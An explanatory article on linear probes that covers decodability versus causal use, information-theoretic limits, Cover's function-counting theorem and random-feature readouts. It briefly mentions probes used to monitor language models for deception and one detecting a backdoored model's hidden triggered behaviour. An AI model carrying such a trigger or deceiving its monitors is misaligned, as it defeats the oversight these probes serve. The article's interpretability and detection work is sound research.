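# When linear decodability of a concept does not show that a model uses it

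## What a linear probe measures, and what it means for a model to use a concept

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a neural network's input, or concept, from the numbers the network computes as it processes that input. The concept can be grammatical ("this word is a noun"), factual ("this statement is true") or closer to a state of the model itself ("this reply is deceptive"). If the probe predicts the concept well above chance on examples outside its training set, the concept is *decodable* from the network. Probes are among the most common tools for studying neural networks' internals, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use them in safety work to monitor language models for toxicity, untruthfulness and deception.

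High probe accuracy does not show that a network relies on the concept when it produces its output. A probe can accurately decode a concept from a network's activations even if that information plays no part in the network's later computation.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". Within each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" can include information from "New" and "Orleans". A small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately.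 The model uses the last token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, and it should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is called an *activation*.

In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in two steps. If h is the activation that enters a layer, then leaving out a rescaling operation called layer normalization,

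h′ = h + Attention(h), and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h″ goes on to the next layer. The running total is the *residual stream*, a view of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because layers only add, whatever one layer writes into the stream stays there until a later layer happens to cancel it.

### How to build and score a probe

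Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. The procedure has four steps.

1. Label inputs. The researcher collects, say, 2,000 statements, half of them true, marks each with a label z (1 for true, 0 for false) and sets 400 of them aside.
2. Record activations. The model processes every statement with its weights frozen, and the researcher saves the activation h at one layer and one token, often the last.
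3. Fit the probe. Logistic regression predicts the probability of "true" as σ(w·h + b), where w·h is a weighted sum of the entries of h and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the 1,600 training labels get high probability. The weight vector w is the *probe direction*.
4. Test the probe on the 400 statements from step 1 that it has not met.

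Researchers usually repeat this at every layer. Some skip the regression and set w to the *mean difference*, which is the average activation on the true statements minus the average on the false ones.

The most common score for a probe is accuracy, the share of held-out examples it classifies correctly. Accuracy can only be interpreted against a baseline. If 90% of the statements were true, a probe that always answered "true" would score 90%. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low.

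For a numerical concept, such as a count or a date, the researcher fits a linear regression instead and reports R², which is 1 minus the squared prediction errors divided by the total variation of the target. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The third common score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It suits monitoring, where the operator picks the alarm threshold later.

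Probe scores for different concepts are not directly comparable. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed a speech model and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They point out that we cannot definitively conclude from these scores which of the two matters more to the model's activations.

### From thermometer to evidence of use

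Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing them to thermometers placed throughout a network. Their networks classified images, and the probes predicted the same classes from each layer to measure how linearly separable those classes were. In ResNet-50, the probe's error rate fell almost without interruption from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. The probes also helped diagnose networks that trained badly.

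In that setting there is little gap between decoding and using, at least near the output. The network's last layer is itself a linear classifier for the same classes, so a probe just before it performs much the same classification. Alain and Bengio added that one could also fit probes to other labels. Those labels have no such connection to the network's own task. For example, a translation model has no output for "past tense", even if a probe can decode tense from its activations.

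Researchers in language processing adopted the method using such labels. Belinkov reports that they interpreted good probe scores as evidence of different things: the quality of the activations, the readability of the information in them, or how the model achieves its behavior. Some argued that a linear probe would reveal the features the network uses because the probe is too simple to compute them itself. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the related practice of using probe accuracy to measure how strongly a layer encodes a concept, and warns that probe accuracy produces false positives when used to measure importance.

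The word "represents" has probably encouraged readers to infer use from decodability. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that in machine learning any internal vector is called a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for states that help to explain what a system does. A probe result easily supports the claim that a model represents a concept in the first sense, but readers then take the claim in the second sense.

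### A network that carries a concept and ignores it

A simple example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each independently equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its hidden layer copies them, so the activation is h = (x₁, x₂). Its output layer has weights (1, 0), so the output is y = x₁.

A probe for the concept "x₂ is positive" finds the direction (0, 1) and classifies held-out inputs with 100% accuracy and an AUROC of 1. But flipping x₂ in the hidden layer, for example from +1 to −1, never changes the output y, because x₂ has a weight of zero in y. A probe for "x₁ is positive" has the same accuracy and AUROC, but flipping x₁ does flip the output.

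Refining the probe would not reveal the difference. Harding divides a network at the probed layer into an upstream system, which computes the activation, and a downstream system, which turns the activation into an output. The probe's score depends only on the upstream system and the labels, but whether the network uses the concept depends on the downstream system. Changing the output weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) makes the output depend only on x₂, which it previously ignored, but leaves both probes' scores unchanged.

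Correlations between properties make it harder to tell which one a model uses. If x₂ agrees with x₁ on 90% of inputs, x₂ predicts the output 90% of the time, even though flipping it still doesn't change the output. If a third property never enters the network but agrees with x₁ on 85% of inputs, a probe for it can score 85% just by detecting x₁. Shen and colleagues describe a realistic version of this case. Many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, so a probe that gets the category right 85% of the time may be detecting which word it is.

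Trained networks, like the toy example, can contain decodable information that doesn't affect their output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that process an image as a grid of patches and count the objects in it. In the final layer, probes accurately decode the count from the patches that contain objects, but the activations of those patches have no causal influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the activations of object patches do influence the answer, although probes can only weakly decode the count from them.

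A model *uses* information about a concept when changing that information inside the network changes the output in the way the concept predicts. If an activation marks the subject of a sentence as plural, switching the mark to singular should turn a predicted "are" into "is". Garbling the sentence would not count, because enough damage almost anywhere in a network will do that. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the point with a map of Toronto. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is not using its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate.

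Whether a model uses a concept also depends on the task. If the toy network had a second output equal to x₂, it would use x₂ to compute that output but still not to compute y.

### Why a probe measures access and not presence

Researchers often describe a successful probe as showing that the activations contain information about a concept. In the strict sense of information theory this is rarely a discovery. The mutual information between a concept Z and an activation h is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. The network computes h from the input X and nothing else, and the *data processing inequality* then guarantees that

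I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; X).

Alain and Bengio started from the fact that no layer can add information about a concept that the input lacked. Whether a photograph shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it. Even so, their probes did better at deeper layers. To illustrate the difference between containing information and making it usable, they printed a picture of a lion beside the raw code of an image file. The code held more information, but a person would need the picture to recognize the lion in time to escape.

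The inequality sets an upper limit on the information in a model's activations, and language models may well reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) showed that if a model never gives two sentences the same vectors, its activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. That paper assumed that no two sentences share the same vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved it for standard text-generating transformers with smooth activation functions. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts produce different activations at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. Billions of comparisons across six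 language models found no two prompts with the same activations, though deliberately rounding the numbers can still make two prompts match. So even in an untrained model, the last token's activations determine the prompt, and an unlimited decoder could read from them every concept that the prompt determines.

A linear probe is a very limited decoder, and its score therefore measures how accessible the information is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea exact. They fix a family V of permitted predictors and define the usable information as

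I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where each term is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can reach, first without seeing X and then with it. Intercepted messages in cipher have high mutual information with the enemy's plans and almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Decryption creates usable information, which the data processing inequality forbids for the ordinary kind. If V contains only linear regressions with fixed noise, usable information reduces to R² times the variance of the target, so the R² of a linear probe measures what a linear reader can get out of the activations.

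The toy network shows the difference if the concept is "x₁ and x₂ have the same sign". The activation (x₁, x₂) fully determines whether the concept holds, yet logistic regression on it learns weights of zero and performs at chance. If the hidden layer has a third entry, the product x₁x₂, the probe classifies perfectly. The product adds no information, because it is computed from x₁ and x₂, and the network still outputs x₁.

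Even a strong probe may not recover all the information a representation holds. In theory, BERT, an early transformer, must hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a fixed vector for the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep nonlinear probes on both, and in six of eleven languages the probes recovered no more from BERT than from the fixed vectors. They concluded that the field should study ease of extraction and define it properly.

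Linear access matters in particular because attention steps and MLPs both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a weight matrix, which takes weighted sums of its entries. The next component could therefore extract a linearly decodable concept in a single step, but whether it does depends on that component's weights.

### Four claims

The sentence "the model represents this concept" can stand for any of four claims, each of which asserts more than the one before.

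1. Decodability: a linear probe predicts the concept from the activations well above chance on held-out examples.
2. Training: the concept is decodable because of what the network learned, and would not be so readable without it.
3. Use: changing the information inside the network changes the output in the way the concept predicts.
4. Belief or intention: the model holds the concept as something like a belief (it takes the statement to be true) or an intention (it aims to deceive).

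The stronger conditions in this order do not always imply the weaker ones. In the counting transformers, patching middle-layer activations influenced the answer even though probes could barely decode the count from those activations.

The evidence for decodability is a probe's score on held-out examples, compared with the score from always guessing the most common label and repeated over several data splits. Accuracy on the training examples is not enough, because an activation often has more entries than the researcher has examples, and a linear classifier can then fit practically any labels. Cover's counting theorem makes this precise. For some purposes, decodability is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a hidden harmful behavior that a trigger sets off, where a mean-difference probe detected the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. A probe used as an alarm only needs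 to detect those inputs, whether or not it tracks a cause of the behavior.

A claim that training made a concept decodable should be checked by running the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers alone. A 2% error on a trained copy would therefore not by itself be evidence that the network had learned anything.

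Showing that a model uses a concept requires intervening on its activations and observing the output. Belinkov notes that early probing work largely assumed that models use the properties a probe can decode. Probe scores can still offer some evidence of use. He cites one study in which models tended to rely on the properties that were easier to extract, and others that found a mismatch between what could be extracted and what models used. A good probe score is therefore a reason to run the intervention, and Barez and colleagues also recommend treating it this way.

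Showing that a model has a belief takes more than showing that it uses a concept. Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for a belief-like state: use, accuracy, coherence among related statements, and uniformity across subjects. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones directly tests only accuracy. Claiming that a model intends to deceive would need at least as much support, since the claim concerns what the model is trying to bring about as well as what it takes to be true.

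## Cover's theorem on how many labelings a linear classifier can fit

A probe with enough weights can fit any training labels perfectly. The number of weights it needs follows from a theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. Of all the possible ways to sort N points into two classes, the theorem gives the number that a linear classifier can reproduce without error. Unless the points have some special arrangement, this number depends only on N and the number of dimensions, d.

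### The count

N points have 2^N labelings, because each point can go into either of two classes. A labeling is *separable* if some weight vector w gives every point h in one class a positive score w·h and every point in the other class a negative score. The vectors with a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane through the origin, and the two classes lie on opposite sides of it. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of separable labelings is

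C(N, d) = 2 · [binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, d−1)],

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and is zero if k is larger than n.

*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) defines points as being in *general position* if every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent, meaning that no point in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Random points satisfy this with probability one if every hyperplane through the origin has zero probability of containing a point.

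Appending a constant 1 to every activation turns a probe's bias b into one more weight. This raises d by one, and the hyperplane no longer has to pass through the origin of the original space. A linear classifier with a bias therefore has d = 3 for points in a plane, where general position means that no three points lie on a line.

The formula can be checked by hand on the four corners of a square, where it gives C(4, 3) = 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, which gives eight labelings because either side can be the positive one. It can also split the square into two pairs of neighboring corners, which gives four more, or leave all the corners on one side, which gives two. The two labelings it cannot produce put one pair of diagonally opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class. These are XOR ("exactly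 one of the two") and its complement.

The toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂ had the same problem, because "x₁ and x₂ have the same sign" is one of these two labelings. Adding the product x₁x₂ as another entry raises d to 4, and C(4, 4) = 16, so every labeling becomes separable. The theorem holds for any d numbers computed from the input, as long as the resulting vectors are in general position, so random nonlinear functions of the input are an easy way to raise d.

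### Why the formula holds

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, noted that several authors had already proved the counting formula. They used variants of an argument by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, which counts the regions into which hyperplanes divide space. Cover also gave a new proof that adds the points one at a time. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version of this proof.

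Suppose N points have one of their C(N, d) separable labelings, and we add a new point p. If some hyperplane that separates the N points this way passes through p, we can tilt it slightly to put p in either class without moving any old point across it. The old labeling then extends to two separable labelings of the N + 1 points.

If no separating hyperplane passes through p, every separating hyperplane has p on the same side, and the old labeling extends in only one way. If two weight vectors both produced the old labeling but put p on opposite sides, some weighted average of them would give p a score of zero. That average would still separate the old points, because a weighted average of two positive scores is positive and a weighted average of two negative scores is negative. It would therefore define a separating hyperplane through p, contradicting the assumption that none exists.

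The new total is therefore the old total plus the number of old labelings that a hyperplane through p can separate. The weight vector of such a hyperplane is at right angles to p, which leaves it d − 1 dimensions to vary in. Projecting the old points into those dimensions changes none of their scores and keeps them in general position, so the number of labelings is C(N, d−1). This gives the recursion

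C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

One point has two labelings in any number of dimensions. In one dimension, the count stays at 2 as points are added, because the only choice is the sign of a single weight. In two dimensions, the counts for one, two, three and four points are 2, 4, 6 and 8. In three dimensions, they are 2, 4, 8 and 14, and a fifth point brings the count to 14 + 8 = 22 of the 32 possible labelings. Apart from the starting 2s, each count is the sum of two earlier ones, as in Pascal's triangle, which is why the formula contains binomial coefficients.

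### Two points per weight

The share of labelings that are separable is C(N, d) / 2^N. This equals the chance that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads, which makes the share's behavior at large d easy to follow. The table uses d = 4,096, a common width for the residual stream of a language model.

| Points N | N/d | Share of labelings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|---|
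| 4,096 | 1 | all |
| 6,000 | 1.46 | all but fewer than one in 10^170 |
| 8,192 | 2 | exactly half |
| 9,000 | 2.20 | about one in 10^17 |

With 6,000 points there are 5,999 tosses, which produce about 3,000 heads on average with a standard deviation of 39. An inseparable labeling corresponds to at least 4,096 heads, which is 28 standard deviations above the average. With 9,000 points the average is about 4,500 heads, and a separable labeling corresponds to fewer than 4,096, which is more than eight standard deviations below the average. With 8,192 points there are 8,191 tosses, so exactly one of the two sides comes up fewer than 4,096 times. By symmetry, that side is heads half the time.

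For d = 4,096, the share of separable labelings falls abruptly, from 99% at roughly 7,980 points to 1% at roughly 8,410. The decline is much more gradual in three dimensions, where the share is 50% at six points and still 9% at ten.

Cover proposed 2d as the natural *separating capacity* of a linear classifier with d weights, or two points per weight. If randomly labeled points are added one at a time until no hyperplane can separate them, the number separated before that happens has a mean and median of 2d. For almost every set of 2d points, half of the possible labelings are separable. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is instead the largest N for which at least one set of N points is separable under every labeling, and it equals d for hyperplanes through the origin.

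### What this implies for training accuracy

The earlier probe for true statements has 1,600 training examples and activations of 4,096 entries, so N is well below d and a perfect fit exists for every labeling. Requiring a particular score on each example gives 1,600 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, and such equations always have a solution if they are independent. The probe could also reach 100% training accuracy on labels assigned by coin flip, or on whether each statement contains an even number of letters. A linear regression could reach a training R² of 1 for any list of numbers. Perfect training accuracy here results from the width of the layer, so it is not evidence that the activations encode truth.

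More data makes a perfect fit to arbitrary labels impossible in practice, but an imperfect fit can still look like a weak signal. The theorem counts only labelings reproduced without error, and Cover left the number that are separable with a few errors for later work. If 40,000 points in 4,096 dimensions are labeled by coin flips, some hyperplane almost certainly fits the first 7,900 perfectly, and it should get about half of the other 32,100 right by chance. Its accuracy on all 40,000 is then about 60%, even though the labels have no connection to the activations. This is a rough lower bound, since the best hyperplane does at least as well.

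When the number of training labels is far above a probe's capacity, chance is a poor explanation for a perfect fit, and the labels must be related in some way to how the activations are arranged. For example, a probe with 4,096 weights could fit only about one in 10^17 random labelings of 9,000 training examples without error. Few probing studies have enough labeled examples to rely on this reasoning.

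### When the training labels leave a new point open

A researcher wants a probe to classify statements it has not seen. Cover asked when the training labels settle the class of a new point p. He called p *ambiguous* if one hyperplane that separates the training points puts p in the positive class and another puts it in the negative class. This happens exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through p, and the recursion has already counted those labelings. If all separable labelings of the training points are equally likely, the probability that p is ambiguous is

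C(N, d−1) / C(N, d).

For the corners of a square and a fifth point in general position, that is 8/14, or 57%.

In the limit of large d with N/d held fixed, the probability is 1 for N/d up to 2, and 1/(N/d − 1) beyond that. The second expression comes from the binomial sum. When N is more than twice d, each of the last terms in the sum is about N/d − 1 times the one before it. Going from d to d − 1 removes the last term, which shrinks the sum by about the same factor.

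The probability that a new point is ambiguous falls slowly as training points are added. With three training points per dimension, half of new points are still ambiguous. Reducing that to 10% takes eleven per dimension, or about 45,000 labeled examples for activations of 4,096 entries. At 9,000 examples, almost no random labeling is separable, but one that is still leaves about 84% of new points ambiguous. Cover drew attention to this gap because the common belief that a large training set determines the classifier is misleading for random labels.

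An ambiguous point can still be classified correctly. The training labels and the restriction to hyperplanes don't determine its label, so the fitting method does. Cover's report explicitly set aside two things that help in practice: examples of the same class often cluster together, and some training methods place the hyperplane midway between the clusters. These can matter a great deal, as with the truth probe trained on 1,600 examples. Since 1,601 is less than 4,096, every new statement in general position with the training set is ambiguous. The count alone therefore gives no reason to expect the probe to classify most new statements correctly. If it does, the success must come from how the activations are arranged and which of the many available hyperplanes the fitting method tends to select.

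### Why a held-out test answers the crudest objection

Cover's theorem shows that when examples are few, a linear classifier with thousands of weights can fit almost any labeling of them, so a probe's training accuracy is meaningless. This objection to probing does not apply to accuracy on held-out examples.

*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, considers a fixed classifier tested on examples that were not used to train it. The share of these examples that it gets wrong estimates its error rate on the whole population. This holds however many weights the classifier has, because the weights were not fitted to the labels of those examples.

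Suppose the researcher labels all 2,000 statements by coin flip, trains on 1,600 and tests on 400. Training accuracy can still be 100%, but test accuracy will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The chance of scoring 60% or more on the test set is about 4 in 100,000. A held-out accuracy of 90% on balanced classes therefore cannot plausibly come from memorizing arbitrary labels.

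This protection depends on the test examples being new. If a test statement is a slightly reworded training statement, a probe can succeed by recognizing it. A probe can also memorize an arbitrary label for each word and then score well on new sentences that contain the same words, which is why researchers also run controls with random labels. Choosing among many probes by their test scores also inflates the result. The best of 50 independent probes that are all guessing would average between 55% and 56% on 400 examples, so a researcher who searches over layers needs a separate set of examples for the final score.

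Even with these precautions, a good held-out score shows only that the concept is decodable, and not that the network uses it.

### Real labelings are not random

The calculations of capacity and ambiguity treat all labelings as equally likely, but real concepts are not random draws from the 2^N possibilities. An essay on 37steps, a site about pattern recognition, raises this objection from experience. Its author had taught Cover's result to hundreds of students over 25 years as a reason to avoid spaces with many dimensions relative to the sample size. In pattern recognition, the result had led to a rule of thumb to use at most half as many features as examples. The author stopped teaching this after neural networks and support vector machines (another kind of classifier) kept giving good results with more features than the rule allowed.

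The essay accepts the mathematics but objects that people choose classification problems that make sense and measurements that put similar objects close together. Similar objects then tend to share a class, and the scrambled labelings that make up nearly all of the 2^N hardly ever come up.

This objection is a good argument against using the theorem to predict that a probe will fail on new data. The "almost none" in the table also needs context, because one in 10^17 of the labelings of 9,000 points is still more than 10^2,600 labelings, and a concept that people care about may well be among them. But when there are fewer examples than dimensions, perfect training accuracy still isn't evidence that the labels are sensible, because a linear classifier can fit senseless labels perfectly too.

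### Real activations may span fewer dimensions

General position is the other assumption that real data can violate. For a classifier with a bias on points in the plane, d = 3, and the formula gives all 8 labelings of three points as separable. But if the points lie on one line, no hyperplane can separate the middle point from the outer two. Only 6 labelings are then separable, which is C(3, 2), the count for d = 2.

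*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) covers the general case. Let r be the dimension of the space the points span, and let s be the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s = r, the number of separable labelings is exactly C(N, s). If s < r, it lies strictly between C(N, s) and C(N, r). So d overstates what a probe can fit when the activations span fewer than d dimensions and there are more examples than dimensions spanned.

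They also extend capacity to such data, defining it as the largest N for which at least half of the labelings are separable for almost every choice of N points from the data. This capacity equals twice the smallest dimension spanned by any non-negligible part of the data. For example, if every data point has at most s nonzero entries, the capacity of a linear classifier on the raw data is 2s, however long the vectors are.

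The word "smallest" makes this a worst-case guarantee, and the number can be much higher for typical samples. For example, suppose activations for ten topics lie in ten independent 50-dimensional subspaces, one per topic. The capacity is 100, because all the examples might come from one topic. But a probe's weights can be set separately for each subspace, so with 800 examples, 80 from each topic, nearly nine in ten of all labelings are separable, compared with practically none if all 800 come from one topic.

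Capacity depends on the dimension of the data's linear span, which can be far larger than the number of ways the data vary. Points of the form (1, t, t², …, t^(d−1)) vary only in t, yet any d of them with different values of t are linearly independent, so they have the full capacity of 2d. Häberle and Bölcskei show more generally that curved data with s degrees of freedom have a capacity of at least 2s, and more if the data bend through many directions. A concept space with few underlying factors therefore does not by itself protect against overfitting if the network maps those factors onto a curved surface in its activations.

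Measured activations also rarely lie exactly in a smaller subspace. They may vary a great deal along some directions and only slightly along the rest, but in the theorem a direction with even slight variation counts as a full dimension. A probe can use such a direction by giving it a large weight, since a weight of 1,000 on an entry that varies by a thousandth has the same effect as a weight of 1 on an entry that varies by 1. Regularization, which penalizes large weights during fitting, limits the probe's use of these directions and so reduces the number of labelings it can fit in practice. The width of a layer is then only an upper limit on the probe's effective number of dimensions. Fitting the same probe with the same penalty to shuffled training labels directly measures how much it can still memorize.

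## How random networks make concepts linearly readable

A linear readout on a layer of random, untrained units often classifies new inputs correctly, though Cover's theorem alone gives no reason to expect this. Such a layer computes *random features*, nonlinear functions of the input with randomly drawn weights. It applies the same functions to every input, and similar inputs get similar features. If some weighted sum of these features tracks a concept across all inputs, training a readout on a limited number of examples can find that sum, and it will also work on new inputs.

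### XOR from a few random units

In the toy network, a linear probe could detect whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign only once the layer also contained their product. Adding random units also makes this possible, without anyone having to know which product to add.

Take a hidden unit with random weights w = (w₁, w₂) and output relu(w·x), where relu(t) equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. Since relu(t) = (t + |t|)/2 for every number t,

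relu(w·x) = (w·x)/2 + |w·x|/2.

The first term is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it doesn't help with XOR. The second term is more useful because it depends only on the concept. On the four inputs (±1, ±1), |w·x| equals |w₁ + w₂| when the signs agree and |w₁ − w₂| when they differ.

A readout therefore has to cancel the linear terms. This takes at most three units, because any three vectors with two entries each have a weighted sum equal to zero, with weights that are not all zero. These weights leave only the |w·x| terms, whose total takes one value when the signs agree and another when they differ. Apart from coincidences of probability zero, this fails only if all the units output 0 on the same two inputs. No readout could then tell those inputs apart, although the signs agree in only one of them. With k normally distributed weight vectors (k at least 3), the chance of failure is 4^(1−k),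 which is 1 in 16 for three units and about 1 in 16,000 for eight.

Four inputs leave nothing to generalize to, so now let x₁ and x₂ be any real numbers. Consider a readout that gives a weight of +1 to every unit whose two weights have the same sign, gives −1 to every other unit, and averages the results. For given sizes of w₁ and w₂, all four combinations of signs are equally likely. Averaging over them cancels the linear terms and leaves

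½ · sign(x₁x₂) · min(|w₁x₁|, |w₂x₂|),

which is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative when they differ. A wide layer comes close to this average. With 1,000 units and standard normal weights, the readout's value at each of the four corners is +0.23 or −0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 across random draws of the layer. Inputs with x₁ or x₂ near zero need more units, because the average there is smaller.

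This readout's weights do not depend on labeled data, so it cannot have memorized any examples. The concept can be decoded from the layer on new inputs, but training did not put it there and no later component uses it.

### Extreme learning machines

Fitting only the output weights of a random hidden layer is a learning method called the *extreme learning machine*. For m training inputs x₁, …, x_m with labels y, its simplest version has three steps.

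1. Draw random weights w_k and biases b_k for K hidden units, and freeze them.
2. Compute the m × K matrix H, whose entry for input i and unit k is g(w_k·x_i + b_k), with g a nonlinear function such as relu.
3. Choose the output weights β that minimize the squared error ‖Hβ − y‖². The solution is β = H⁺y, where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. If several choices fit equally well, this one has the smallest weights.

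Step 3 is the same calculation as fitting a linear-regression probe to an untrained layer.

Guang-Bin Huang and colleagues gave the method its name in the 2000s. Critics disputed both the name and the novelty, a question of credit that does not affect the mathematics. Frank Rosenblatt had described a perceptron with a random hidden layer and a trained output layer by 1962. A letter to the journal *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* also cited papers from the late 1980s on radial basis function networks, which had already suggested random, untrained hidden weights. Huang replied that there were subtle differences, and in 2015 he defended the work as a unifying framework for several kinds of network. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, also trace the idea to Rosenblatt's machine.

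### What a very wide random layer computes

A *kernel* is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are and equals the inner product of some feature vectors for x and y. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, showed how to approximate a chosen kernel with random features. For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), the recipe is to draw D frequency vectors ω from a standard normal distribution and compute cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each, divided by √D. Because cos A cos B + sin A sin B = cos(A − B), the inner product of the features of x and y is

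z(x)·z(y) = average over the D frequencies of cos(ω·(x − y)).

The expected value of this cosine is exactly k(x, y), so the inner product approaches the kernel as D grows. For a given pair of inputs, the chance of an error of at least ε is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2). With 2,048 frequencies (4,096 features), the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is below 1 in 10,000. The inner products of random ReLU features approach other kernels in the same way.

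The limit explains why the readout generalizes. If the readout's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors, Σ c_i z(x_i), then its score for a new input x is close to Σ c_i k(x_i, x). The readout therefore scores x by its similarity to the labeled examples. Sums of this form, together with their limits, make up the kernel's function space.

Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, bounded the error on new data. Let φ(x; w) be a bounded feature with random parameters w drawn from a distribution p(w). Their result covers targets of the form

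f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw, with |α(w)| ≤ C·p(w).

These targets are part of the kernel's function space. With K random features and m training examples, the fitted readout's expected loss on new data exceeds that of the best such target by at most a constant times C·(1/√K + 1/√m), with high probability. The 1/√K term comes from having finitely many features, and the 1/√m term from having finitely many examples. The XOR readout has the same form as these targets, with C = 1, because it weights each unit by +1 or −1. However, the bound assumes bounded features, and ReLU units with normal weights are unbounded.

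Random features can compete with conventional kernel classifiers in practice, but the kind of feature matters as well as the number. On a census dataset with 32,000 training examples, Rahimi and Recht reached 14.9% error in 9 seconds with 500 random frequencies, while a conventional kernel classifier took 7 minutes to reach 15.1%. On a forest-cover dataset, 5,000 random frequencies gave 11.6% error, compared with 2.2% for the conventional classifier. Features that recorded which cell of a random grid each input fell into also reached 2.2%.

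### Concepts that need too many random features

In principle, a wide enough layer of random ReLU features can make any concept linearly readable if it is a continuous function of the input. Sun and Gilbert (2018), in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, proved that the function space of these features is universal, meaning it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. They also proved that compositions of functions from this space can be much harder to approximate than the functions themselves. Universality does not limit how many features a concept needs, and for some concepts the number is impractically large.

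A concept is harder to read linearly from random features if it varies quickly compared with the kernel. A target is smooth relative to the kernel if it puts little weight on frequencies the layer rarely samples. For example, if a one-dimensional input has cosine features with standard normal frequencies, frequencies near 5 are about 270,000 times rarer than frequencies near 0. A target that gives both ranges similar weight then needs a C about 270,000 times larger than a target with weight only near 0. Since the error bound contains C/√K, the width K needed for a given bound grows with the square of C.

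When inputs have many dimensions, even simple polynomials require many random features. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studied inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. A linear readout from between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) random features does about as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ, even with unlimited training data. For d = 100, this suggests that a layer with fewer than about 10,000 units supports only concepts that are linear in the input. Detecting whether two particular coordinates out of 100 have the same sign would take more units, although three or four were enough when there were only two coordinates. In simulations with up to 100 dimensions, random features did no better than a constant guess on a simple quadratic target. The theorem applies to very large d, and real data usually vary much more in some directions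 than in others, so a random layer may do better on them.

The ReLU formula also shows that width alone is sometimes not enough. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a ReLU without a bias is the sum of a linear function and an even one, meaning one that stays the same when every input changes sign. The product x₁x₂x₃ is not linear, and it changes sign when all three inputs do. A linear readout of bias-free ReLU units therefore cannot classify the sign of this product correctly on all eight inputs (±1, ±1, ±1), however many units there are. Giving the units random biases removes this particular obstacle.

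The *parity* of several ±1 inputs is their product, and XOR is the parity of two inputs. Parities of many inputs are the standard hard case. There are 2^n parities of n inputs, one for each subset, and they are uncorrelated when the inputs are random, so they form a full set of perpendicular axes for the space of functions on n bits. K features span at most K dimensions of this space, so the R² values that linear readouts can reach for all the parities add up to at most K. With 4,096 features and 20 inputs, the average R² is at most 4,096/2²⁰, or about 0.4%. A layer could have a feature that computes one particular parity, which a linear readout would then recover perfectly, but a random layer isn't designed to favor the parity a researcher asks about.

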